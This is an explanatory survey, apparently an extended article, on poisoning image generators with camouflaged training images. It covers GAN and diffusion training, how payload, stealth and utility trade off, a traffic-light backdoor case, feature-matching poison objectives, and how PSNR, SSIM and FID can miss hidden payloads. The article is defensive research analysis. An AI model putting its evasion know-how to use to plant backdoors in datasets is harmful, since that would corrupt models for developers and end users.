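# Camouflaged poisoned training images for generative models: stealth, hidden payload and generator quality

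## What is a camouflaged poisoned image, and what must its maker achieve?

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces new images resembling those in its training set. Developers often take training images from public datasets or the open web, in numbers too large for anyone to check each image. This makes data poisoning possible: an attacker adds, alters or selects some of the training images so that the trained generator does something its owner never intended. A poisoned image is camouflaged when it passes for an ordinary training image.

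*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy, poisoning that changes its behaviour on particular inputs, and "backdoor" poisoning, which causes misbehaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern. Much of this vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, models that assign a label to an image, so the hidden lesson, or payload, is usually a wrong label. A generator produces images, so its payload can be a road sign with the wrong number on it, or just two features that appear together more often than they should.

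"Camouflage" has another meaning in this literature. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who slips two sets of images into a classifier's training data. The poison set would make the classifier mislabel one chosen picture, and the "camouflage" set hides that effect on the model by cancelling it, so a classifier trained on both behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the owner to delete the camouflage set, as privacy law may allow, the owner retrains without it, and the poison takes effect. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work, again with classifiers. For image generators, the relevant meaning is the simpler one, a training picture that looks clean.

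### How the generators learn

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pits two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set rather than from $G$. Training alternates between the two. One update makes $D$ better at telling real images from generated ones, and the next changes $G$ so that $D$ errs more often:

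$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses that the generator has no direct access to real images. It learns about the training set, including any poisoned images, only through the discriminator's error signal. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, given unlimited capacity, adversarial training has a single optimum. At that optimum, the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half of being real. The objective does not distinguish planted images from legitimate ones.

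Diffusion models get to the same goal by another route. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs the other way. In the standard recipe, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, each training step takes an image $x_0$, picks one of 1,000 noise levels $t$ at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

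$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so less of the image survives. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and is trained to predict the noise, with the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$ as the loss. To generate a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at every step. Ho and colleagues chose a version of this loss that gives relatively little weight to the lightest noise levels, because they wanted the network to concentrate on harder denoising. A faint pixel pattern can be detected only at those light levels, so this choice probably hinders an attacker who relies on one.

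Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first train an autoencoder. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. They then train a diffusion model only on the latents, using the same noise-prediction loss with $z$ in place of $x$. A typical encoder reduces a 256×256 image to a 32×32 latent, according to *LDM-is-AE* (2026). To make a new image, the diffusion model generates a latent and the decoder turns it into an image in a single pass.

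The encoder and decoder stay frozen while the diffusion model trains, and one autoencoder can serve many different diffusion models. Some recent designs drop this arrangement. *SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains the autoencoder and the diffusion model jointly, and *LDM-is-AE* has no separate autoencoder, though it reports that existing latent models still largely depend on a fixed, pre-trained one.

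The frozen encoder both hinders and helps a poisoner. The diffusion model receives the encoder's output instead of pixels. Rombach and colleagues wanted that output to leave out high-frequency, imperceptible detail, and the diffusion model learns nothing from an alteration that the encoder discards. But an attacker who has a copy of the encoder can work out in advance what the diffusion model will receive from any image, and Rombach and colleagues published theirs.

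The size of the training set affects how much of a single training image the finished generator reproduces. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on progressively larger sets and sorted their outputs by distance to the nearest training image. With few training images, the models mostly produced near-copies. As the sets grew, new images gradually replaced the copies, though wider networks kept copying up to larger set sizes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, a model trained on 7,310 images still produced both copies and new images. A generator trained on a small dataset may therefore reproduce a lone poisoned image almost whole, while in a large dataset the image probably has to act together with many others like it.

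### Payload, stealth and utility

Suppose an attacker has replaced 1,000 of the 50,000 images in a training set, a poison rate of 2%. Let $G$ be the generator that the clean set would have produced, and $G'$ the one that the poisoned set produces. The attacker needs three conditions to hold at the same time.

- **Payload.** $G'$ produces the attacker's chosen content clearly more often than $G$ would, either all the time or when a trigger is present.
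- **Stealth.** Each poisoned image stays close to a clean one, close enough that neither a person nor a statistical check picks it out.
- **Utility.** Apart from the payload, $G'$ performs like $G$.

Researchers commonly measure closeness with PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel similarity score, and a generator's quality with FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Stealth is the least settled of the conditions. Di and colleagues require that their altered images not look suspicious or wrongly labelled to a human, and concede that this test is subjective. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, found no standard way to measure the stealth of a poisoning attack. They propose ranking attacks by what a very simple detector would have to know about the clean data to notice them: the number of images, then how often each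 feature occurs, then how often each pair of features occurs together. An attacker who replaces 1,000 of 50,000 images, instead of adding 1,000, passes the check on the number of images because the total doesn't change. Checking pairs quickly becomes laborious, since 40 labelled features make 780 pairs, and the attacker may have chosen a feature that nobody labelled.

Dropping any one condition makes the others much easier to meet. Without stealth, the attacker can plant 1,000 plain copies of the picture that the generator is supposed to learn. The training distribution becomes

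$$p_{\text{train}} = 0.98\,p_{\text{clean}} + 0.02\,p_{\text{poison}}$$

and an ideal generator reproduces it, so that about 200 of every 10,000 outputs show the planted picture and the rest are fine. But anyone who looks at 100 training images at random has an 87% chance of meeting at least one copy. Without a payload, the attacker can leave the images alone, and there is no attack. Giving up utility is a less clear-cut case, since how much it helps depends on what the payload is. An attacker who is content with damage can spread small changes over a large part of the training set, and Mohus and colleagues observe that ordinary data poisoning of generators has mostly produced just that, a broad loss of quality with little control over what appears.

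The equation also shows why it is hard to meet all three requirements at once. If the poisoned images look like clean ones, $p_{\text{poison}}$ is close to $p_{\text{clean}}$, so the mixture is also close to $p_{\text{clean}}$, and a generator that learns it faithfully will produce clean-looking pictures. The payload therefore has to be carried by a signal that people overlook but training picks up, perhaps a difference in the latents, a detail in a corner, or the proportions in which ordinary images occur. Strengthening that signal in each image makes it easier to see, while poisoning more images with a weak signal raises the poison rate and puts utility at risk. This argument assumes an ideal learner. Real networks have limited capacity and train on finite data, and an attacker might exploit the ways they depart from the ideal, so the argument doesn't prove that the three requirements can't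 be met together.

### Who controls the training?

All of this assumes that the attacker can alter only the images, but many published attacks assume much more access. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of models that link images with text, separates data poisoning, where the attacker controls only the dataset, from training control, where the attacker trains the model and then releases it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives an everyday example of each. A victim downloads a poisoned dataset from a public repository, or lacks the computing power to train a model and pays someone else to do it.

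The difference matters for camouflage because in a data-only attack the victim's code and loss function are the ordinary ones, so the images have to carry the payload. An attacker who controls training can write the payload into the loss instead. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) does this with a two-part loss. One part keeps the generator's outputs normal for normal random inputs, and the other makes it produce a target image when the input comes from a trigger distribution. The paper calls the first goal "attack stealth" and the second "target fidelity". Stealth in this sense is a property of the finished model's everyday output, which comes under utility in the list above, and it doesn't require any training image to look harmless. An attacker who tampers with an already trained generator may not need access to the training data at all.

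Results of this kind show that one network can hold both a payload and normal behaviour, which is useful to an attacker who can alter only the training data. They give no evidence that innocent-looking images could have put the payload there. Even in data-only work, "stealth" does not always refer to how an individual training image looks. Mohus and colleagues, who alter only the data, define it as leaving the finished model's performance and the frequency of the targeted features unchanged.

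It is realistic to assume that an attacker has access only to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that an outsider can in practice manipulate parts of web-scale training sets. The finding in its title concerns language models and would need testing on images before being applied to them, but it is a reason to consider the count of 1,000 as well as the rate of 2%.

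### An early case: the rain remover that changed traffic lights

*Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Tian and colleagues, 2019) poisoned a generator through its training data and measured both the hidden payload and the effect on the generator's ordinary task. The main target was a network that removes raindrops from a car's camera images. It learns from pairs of photographs that show the same scene with and without drops. Ding and colleagues inserted a red traffic light into the rainy image of some pairs and a green one at the same spot in the clean image. The trained network removed raindrops as before but also turned red lights green. Another version changed a speed limit from 30 to 80 km/h, and a third changed the light only when a cartoon pattern, the trigger, was in view. They repeated the attack on a network that sharpens low-resolution images.

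The table gives their figures. "Payload gain" is the rise in PSNR between the altered object and the object the attacker wanted, as a share of the final score. A higher number means a stronger payload. The last two columns give the drop in PSNR and SSIM, a similarity score based on image structure, on the network's proper task.

| Network and hidden task | Pairs poisoned | Pixels changed | Payload gain | PSNR loss | SSIM loss |
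|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain removal, speed sign | 6.25% | 0.173% | 27.92% | 0.73% | 0.01% |
| Rain removal, traffic light | 6.25% | 0.103% | 53.05% | 0.66% | 0.13% |
| Rain removal, light with trigger | 6.25% | 0.441% | 44.16% | 1.56% | 0.35% |
| Rain removal, light in unnoticed spot | 10% | 0.031% | 38.56% | 0.81% | 0.07% |
| Sharpening, traffic light | 20% | 0.008% | 44.07% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
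| Sharpening, speed sign | 20% | 0.023% | 17.64% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Sharpening, sign with trigger | 20% | 0.046% | 17.23% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| Sharpening, sign in unnoticed spot | 20% | 0.036% | 33.90% | 0.23% | 0.12% |

The payload works here with little loss of utility, but the poison rates are high. In a set of 50,000 images, 6.25% would be 3,125 images and 20% would be 10,000. These networks also have a correct output for each input, so PSNR can score the result against it. A generator that starts from random noise has no correct output for any single picture, so these utility figures have no direct counterpart there.

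There is much less evidence on stealth. For the "unnoticed spot" rows, Ding and colleagues used a model that predicts where people look, and placed the object where it predicted little attention (later attacks that plant small logos rely on a similar assumption). They show samples of the results but report no trial with human inspectors. Anyone who compared the two halves of a pair closely would find a red light in one and a green light in the other. The rows also don't isolate how much hiding the object reduced the payload gain. For the traffic light, the gain fell from 53.05% to 38.56%, but they had at the same time raised the poison rate, cut the lights per image from five to one, and narrowed the attack to a light at one particular location.

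Ding and colleagues tested an automated defence that sorts training data into two clusters by the network's internal activations, in the hope that the poisoned images will gather in one. The defence failed, because on average each cluster contained half of the poisoned images.

Ding and colleagues left the loss function and the training code alone, so theirs is a data-only attack, although it requires the ability to edit both images of a pair. Because of that requirement, Mohus and colleagues class it among the attacks that need access to or control over training, which seems too strict. Their objection does hold for datasets of single images, where there is no paired image in which the attacker can put the desired output.

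## What do PSNR and FID measure, and which side of the trade-off does each describe?

Ding and colleagues used PSNR to measure both payload and utility in their experiments. For a generator that starts from random noise, researchers usually measure utility with FID instead.

The side of the trade-off that PSNR or FID describes depends on the images being compared. PSNR describes stealth when it compares a poisoned image with its original, and payload when it compares a generated image with the attacker's target. FID can describe stealth or utility, and in one common setup it reflects both utility and payload.

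### PSNR

PSNR condenses the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images into one number. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, use it to score hidden triggers for classifiers and define it through the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x(i,j)-y(i,j)\big)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

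Here $x(i,j)$ and $y(i,j)$ are the values of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of the two images, $m$ and $n$ are the height and width, and MAX is the highest possible pixel value, which is 255 in 8-bit images. In a colour image the average also runs over the red, green and blue channels. Two identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR. The scale is logarithmic, so multiplying the MSE by ten lowers the PSNR by 10 dB. A typical change of 25 grey levels per pixel gives a PSNR of about 20 dB, 8 levels about 30 dB, and 2.5 levels about 40 dB.

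If an attacker changes no pixel by more than 8 grey levels, the PSNR can't fall below $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/64) = 30.1$ dB, whatever the pattern. It reaches that minimum when every pixel changes by the full 8, which makes the MSE 64. If the changes are random and spread evenly between −8 and +8, their mean square is $8^2/3 = 21.3$ and the PSNR is about 34.8 dB. Noise that faint is hard to see in a detailed photograph.

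Suppose the attacker instead pastes a logo of 32×32 pixels into an image of 512×512. Inside the logo the mean squared change is 2,500, or typically 50 grey levels, which is easy to see. But the logo covers only 1/256 of the image, so the MSE over the whole image is $2{,}500/256 = 9.8$ and the PSNR is about 38.2 dB. That is more than 3 dB higher than the PSNR of the nearly invisible noise. In an image of 1,024×1,024 pixels, the same logo would give a PSNR of 44.3 dB, because each doubling of the image's sides adds 6 dB. PSNR depends only on the squared change averaged over the whole image, so it doesn't show where the change lies.

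This affects comparisons between published attacks. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) compares a faint pattern spread over entire training images for a classifier with BadNets, an older attack that stamps a white block of 4×4 pixels in a corner. On CIFAR-10 the faint pattern scored higher, as expected, with 40.9 dB against 23.8 dB for the block. But CIFAR-10 images measure only 32×32 pixels, so the block fills 1/64 of each. In a 512×512 image, the same block would score about 48 dB, more than the faint pattern. That higher score would be partly deserved, because the block would take up much less of the image, but an attentive viewer could still find it.

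PSNR also does not match how people perceive colour. Wang and colleagues put their pattern into the chrominance channels, which carry colour without brightness, because human eyes are less sensitive to them. A variant that altered red, green and blue directly had a higher PSNR on CIFAR-10, at 45.7 dB. PSNR weighs all channels equally, so placing a change where people are less likely to notice it does not raise the score. Wang and colleagues call the measurement of visual fidelity an open problem.

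Two other metrics are designed to reflect more closely what people see. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and arrangement of light and dark in two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures the difference between a trained neural network's internal responses to the two images, so a lower value means a closer match.

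SSIM and PSNR can rank the same attacks in opposite order. Yin and colleagues scored two attacks on CIFAR-10: WaNet, which bends the image slightly, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours. WaNet had the better PSNR (29.95 dB against 20.06 dB) but the worse SSIM (0.773 against 0.923). This is probably because bending the image moves its edges, which lowers SSIM, while reducing the colours changes many pixels but leaves the edges in place.

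These scores also depend on image content. Wang and colleagues' faint pattern had an SSIM of 0.995 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.727 on larger ImageNet photographs, although its PSNR fell by just 3 dB, to 37.7 dB. A smooth patch such as a clear sky has almost no contrast, so even a weak pattern accounts for most of the contrast there and lowers SSIM sharply. Reporting only one of these scores makes it possible to choose the more favorable one.

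All of these scores require the clean original. The attacker has it, and so does a researcher who stages an attack, but a developer who downloads the poisoned image usually doesn't and so can't compute its PSNR. A high PSNR is evidence that the attacker changed the image only slightly, which is related to how easily an inspector would find the image but doesn't measure it directly.

### FID

FID compares two sets of images without pairing them up. Whoever computes it passes every image through Inception-v3, a classifier that learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image the network yields 2,048 numbers, called features. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give a formula for the distance between the two sets of features that is equivalent to

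$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_g) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r) - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ refer to the reference set and the generated set. $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the sets' average feature vectors, and the double bars give the distance between them. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The root sign denotes a matrix square root, and $\text{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The three traces together measure how differently the two sets spread around their averages.

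If the two sets each follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), FID is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* and tested it by damaging real images. FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, swirls or black rectangles. It also rose as they mixed increasing numbers of ImageNet photographs into CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. That mixture is a crude kind of poisoning, and the result supports using FID to detect plainly foreign images, but camouflaged images are designed not to look foreign.

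A toy example with a single feature shows how FID responds to a payload. The formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 across clean images. The poisoned generator produces the payload in a share $p$ of its outputs, and in those outputs the feature is $d$ units higher.

The mean of the generated set rises from 0 to $pd$. Its variance has two sources. Within the ordinary outputs and within the payload outputs the variance is still 1. The gap between the two groups adds $p(1-p)d^2$, which is the variance of a quantity that equals $d$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Hence

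$$\text{FID} = p^2d^2 + \left(\sqrt{1+p(1-p)d^2}-1\right)^2$$

If 2% of outputs shift by 10 units, the mean term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The variance becomes 2.96, its square root is 1.72, and the spread term is $0.72^2 = 0.52$, for an FID of 0.56. If the same 2% shift by only 3 units, the FID is about 0.01. If 20% shift by 10 units, it is about 13.8. These values are illustrative and can't be compared with published scores, because a real FID combines 2,048 features whose variances aren't 1. The proportions are more informative. Ten times as many payload outputs raised the FID almost 25 times, and moving the payload closer to the ordinary images reduced it almost to zero.

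For small and moderate payloads, FID rises roughly with the square of the share of outputs affected. Halving the share of outputs that shift by 3 units, from 2% to 1%, cuts the FID to about a quarter. This favours the attacker, because making a payload rarer reduces its effect on FID faster than it reduces the share of affected outputs.

### Which images are compared?

The table lists the usual pairings. The right-hand column matters because a developer defending a real dataset may be unable to calculate a score that a researcher can calculate in a staged attack.

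| Metric | Images compared | What the number describes | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | A poisoned image and its clean original | Stealth | The original, which usually only the attacker has |
| PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | A generated image and the attacker's target | Payload | Knowledge of the target |
| PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | A restored image and the true one | Utility | A task with one correct output |
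| FID | A set of poisoned images and a set of clean ones | Stealth of the set as a whole | Knowledge of which images are poisoned, and trusted clean images |
| FID | Generated images and a clean reference set | Mainly utility, plus any payload that appears without a trigger | Trusted clean images |
| FID | Generated images and the poisoned training set | Utility mixed with payload | Only the training set and the generator |

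Wang and Kantarcioglu (2024) measure utility and payload separately in *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?*. They attack a consistency model, a relative of the diffusion model that can generate an image in a single step, and their attacker controls the training. For utility, they compute FID between 50,000 images generated without the trigger and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For the payload, they compute the MSE between 64 images generated with the trigger and the target picture. For a fixed pixel scale, MSE and PSNR contain the same information, but a lower MSE means a higher PSNR.

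Nobody activates the trigger while generating the 50,000 images, so the payload does not directly affect that FID. A good score is evidence that the model still performs well on its ordinary task, but not that the model is clean.

FID is harder to interpret as a measure of stealth. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks on classifiers, computes SSIM between each poisoned image and its original, but FID between the poisoned images and clean images of the class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. Suppose an attacker adds an invisible pattern to pictures of frogs and labels them as aeroplanes. SSIM will be close to 1, while FID will be large because frogs don't look like aeroplanes. FID used this way measures how well the pictures fit their new label, which an inspector may well check, but it can't distinguish a visible trigger from an invisible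 one.

For a generator that trains on unlabelled images, the more useful comparison is between the poisoned images and clean images of the same kind. But FID compares the two sets as a whole, so it can be low even when a few images in one set look very odd.

### The reference set decides the answer

In a data-only attack, the developer doesn't know the training set is poisoned and may well use it as the reference. In the toy example, suppose 2% of the training images are poisoned, with the feature shifted by 10 units, and the generator learns none, half or all of the payload.

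| Outputs that show the payload | FID against the clean set | FID against the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.56 | 0 |

The values in the two columns move in opposite directions. Measured against the poisoned set, a generator's score ranges from perfect, if it learned the poison perfectly, to worst, if it learned nothing from it. Developers often save several versions of a generator during training and keep the one with the lowest FID. If the reference set is poisoned, this would tend to select the version that learned the payload best.

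A contaminated reference set hides a payload from FID most effectively when the payload already shows in the Inception-v3 features of the poisoned images. If those images carry a visible logo and the generator reproduces it, the logo appears in both the reference and generated sets, and its effect on FID cancels out. If they look like ordinary pictures but train the generator to produce something quite different, the clean and poisoned reference sets have almost the same Inception features, and the strange outputs raise FID against either.

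Even without poisoning, FID can improve or worsen depending on the reference set. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised scores on ImageReward, an automatic measure of individual image quality. FID also improved when the reference set was either of two collections of face portraits, but it got worse when the reference set was COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet, whose subjects vary widely.

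The generator was the same throughout, but each reference set had its own text prompts. Lee and Pak relate the difference to how tightly a dataset clusters in feature space. Their analysis compares only six datasets, so the explanation is less certain than the reversal itself.

They also found that FID tracked precision (how realistic the individual images are) on the portraits, but tracked recall (how much of the real variety the generator covers) more closely on the more varied sets. An attack that slightly degraded each image but left the variety intact might therefore raise FID on a portrait dataset and hardly change it on COCO. A claim that an attack "preserves FID" applies to the reference set used in the test. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) cautions more generally that scores on different datasets are not necessarily comparable.

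### Weaknesses of FID and whom they help

The oldest criticism of FID is that it depends on sample size. Two samples of the same real images should have an FID of zero, but Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, obtained 24.3 with 2,000 CIFAR images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. One cause, according to *MIND* (2026), is that 2,048 images or fewer are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proved that FID has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can make estimates from finite samples right on average. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

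This bias arises with or without poisoning, and much of it cancels when a developer tests two generators with the same number of images. It is most useful to an attacker who releases a finished model and can advertise an FID computed from a larger sample than a rival used. An attacker who only poisons the training data can't choose the sample size, because the victim runs the evaluation. Random variation between samples helps that attacker more, since it can hide a small rise in FID.

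For a defender, FID's more serious weakness is its use of Inception features. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that a network trained for recognition learns to disregard texture and sharpness, because it must still classify a blurred dog as a dog. Small objects can also have little effect on the features. FID software normally resizes images to 299×299 pixels for Inception-v3, so the 32-pixel logo in a 512-pixel image shrinks to about 19 pixels across. The network then averages its responses over the whole image. A small logo or faint texture used as a payload may therefore leave FID almost unchanged, even when every output contains it.

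But FID can also change sharply when images are altered in ways that nobody sees. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that FID is sensitive to JPEG compression and to the method of resizing, and reports that in extreme cases damaging the images further lowered the score. These findings are consistent with the complaint about texture, since in both cases FID matches human vision poorly. An attacker's imperceptible signal might raise the FID of a poisoned set, but a developer who noticed the rise could reasonably blame it on compression.

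The features also reflect what ImageNet contains. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites findings that FID rates diffusion models lower on face portraits than human judges do, and that the score depends on how closely the generated images match ImageNet's mix of categories. Much of the work on generators uses portraits, so this weakness is relevant to its utility scores.

FID's worst failures come from its Gaussian assumption. FID uses only the mean and covariance, and very different sets can share both. In the one-feature toy example, a generator that produced only +1s and −1s, in equal numbers, would have mean 0 and variance 1, so its FID against a standard bell curve would be zero. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar case with a mixture of four Gaussians.

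Chen produced the effect with actual images by starting from noise and adjusting 512 pictures until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The pictures still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a fresh batch of real photographs scored 58.6. The real photographs scored so high because the sampling bias is severe with only 512 images in each batch. A second test partly avoided this problem by using 25,000 samples. Chen built artificial features that had the same mean and covariance as real ones but formed two separate clusters, and their FID was 2.00, against 1.99 for real features.

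This weakness helps a poisoner less than it seems, because Chen optimised the noise directly against the metric. An attacker who only supplies training images would have to make the rest of the generator's output shift to cancel the payload's effect on the mean and covariance, which is much harder. Attackers who control the training are better placed, since they could add such a condition to the loss function. In either case, the weakness limits what a defender can conclude from a low FID.

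A change in FID also doesn't always mean what people take it to mean. Lee and Kim discuss a standard setting of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that makes the model follow its prompt more closely. Raising it improves the ImageReward scores of individual images but steadily worsens FID on COCO. They conclude that an unchanged FID doesn't prove that a modified generator has kept its image quality, because a fall in quality can leave FID unchanged or even lower it. Papers on poisoning often make this inference when they cite a nearly unchanged FID as proof of utility.

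### What researchers use instead

According to Lee and Kim, FID was still the standard metric in October 2026, though several alternatives now accompany it. *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced the oldest of these in wide use, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). KID uses the same Inception features as FID and measures whether images resemble members of their own set more than members of the other set. Unlike FID, it has an unbiased estimator and makes no Gaussian assumption. But Chen points out that its usual similarity function still can't distinguish sets with the same averages, covariances and third-order statistics.

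According to *APEX* (2026), the 2024 metric CMMD replaces Inception with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and also avoids the Gaussian assumption. *APEX* and *MIND* are also proposed replacements for FID. According to Chen, *MIND* compares the two sets of features along many one-dimensional projections, which reduces both the number of images needed and the risk that matching means and covariances will hide a difference. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* warns that changing the network may not solve the texture problem, because CLIP and DINO, another popular feature network, also pool over the whole image and focus on its content.

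*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) proposes another measure, FDr⁶, which combines Fréchet distances from six networks. The paper observes that the best generators already score better than real validation photographs on FID, which suggests that FID is no longer informative for the best generators. It reports that strong generators remain well behind real photographs on FDr⁶. A payload would have to go undetected in six feature spaces instead of one, which should make an attacker's task harder, but FDr⁶ still compares only means and covariances.

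*AdvFD* (2026) describes recent work that uses Fréchet distances as a training objective for diffusion models. A low FID is weak evidence of quality when the model was trained to lower it, so independent measures have become more necessary. If the objective's reference statistics come from a poisoned dataset, training might also push the generator towards the payload.

Lee and Kim's 2026 proposal could help a defender find out what has changed. It splits the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the total. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 against COCO, one of 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the FID, and Lee and Kim identified it as a tendency towards simple pictures with one subject. A payload that moved the outputs in one direction might stand out in such a breakdown even if it hardly changed the total. This use is a conjecture, since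 Lee and Kim apply the method to ordinary generators.

Chen's proposal, ZID, makes the comparison a statistical test. It combines six measures of how similar images are within each set, then repeatedly shuffles images between the sets to see how often chance would give a score as high. None of 499 shuffles matched the score of the optimised noise. But ZID also detects differences between real photographs and the output of unpoisoned generators, so a positive result doesn't establish poisoning unless a generator trained on trusted data scores clearly lower under the same conditions.

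The other replacements also need trusted data. Lee and Pak found that scores still depended on the reference set when they switched to KID or to DINO features. A poisoned reference set is a problem for any distance between two sets, because a generator that reproduces the reference set exactly will score well on all of them. A developer can avoid this by measuring against a small collection of images from a separate, reliable source, although a small reference set introduces sampling errors.

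## How can a small change to an image teach the generator a different image?

A latent diffusion model learns from the latents its encoder produces, which neither PSNR nor FID measures. Two images can have similar pixels but very different latents, and an attacker can search for such images. The usual method, feature matching, starts from a harmless base image and changes it step by step, keeping its pixels close to the base while moving its latent towards that of a different image, the target. A person who inspects the result sees roughly the base, but the generator trains on something close to the target.

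This might work because many different images must share nearly the same latent. A 256×256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, while a 32×32 latent with four numbers at each position has only 4,096. The overlap rarely matters for ordinary photographs, because the decoder can turn their latents back into close copies of the originals. The attacker therefore needs an image whose latent decodes into a different picture. This is also a weakness, because a defender can decode the latent and see that picture.

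### The classifier attack behind the idea

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, developed feature matching against classifiers. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish, $t$, for a dog, but can alter neither that photograph nor any labels. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, $b$, and computes a poisoned image $p$:

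$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the image towards the fish in feature space, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A human labeller correctly labels the result "dog". The classifier then has to learn to classify a point right beside the fish in feature space as a dog. Its decision boundary shifts to put that point, and often the fish as well, on the dog side.

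Shafahi and colleagues tried this on Inception-v3 with every layer frozen except the last. A single poisoned image among 1,801 training images succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2%. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 of 255 levels, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 42.1 dB. They caution that the perfect success rate is partly due to the last layer having more weights than there were training images, which let it fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

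A single poisoned image failed once all the layers could train. The early layers adjusted until the poisoned image was back among the other images of its labelled class, while the target stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues needed 50 poisoned images to reach a success rate of about 60% on CIFAR-10. They made these from varied bases and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. The overlay reduces stealth, though they considered it often hard to recognise at 30% in such small images. They found it noticeable at 50%.

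This difference makes latent diffusion models, with their frozen encoders, an attractive target.

### Disguised images

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, applied feature matching to generators. They start from US copyright law, which requires a claimant to show that the accused had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. The natural way to show access is to find the work in the training set. Lu and colleagues asked whether a training set could contain the information in a work without containing any image that looks like it. The developer could then be the one hiding the images, though Lu and colleagues also warn that companies might collect such images by accident.

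Their objective has the same two parts as the classifier attack:

$$\min_{x_d}\; \alpha\,D_1(x_b,x_d) + D_2\big(\mathcal{E}(x_c),\mathcal{E}(x_d)\big)$$

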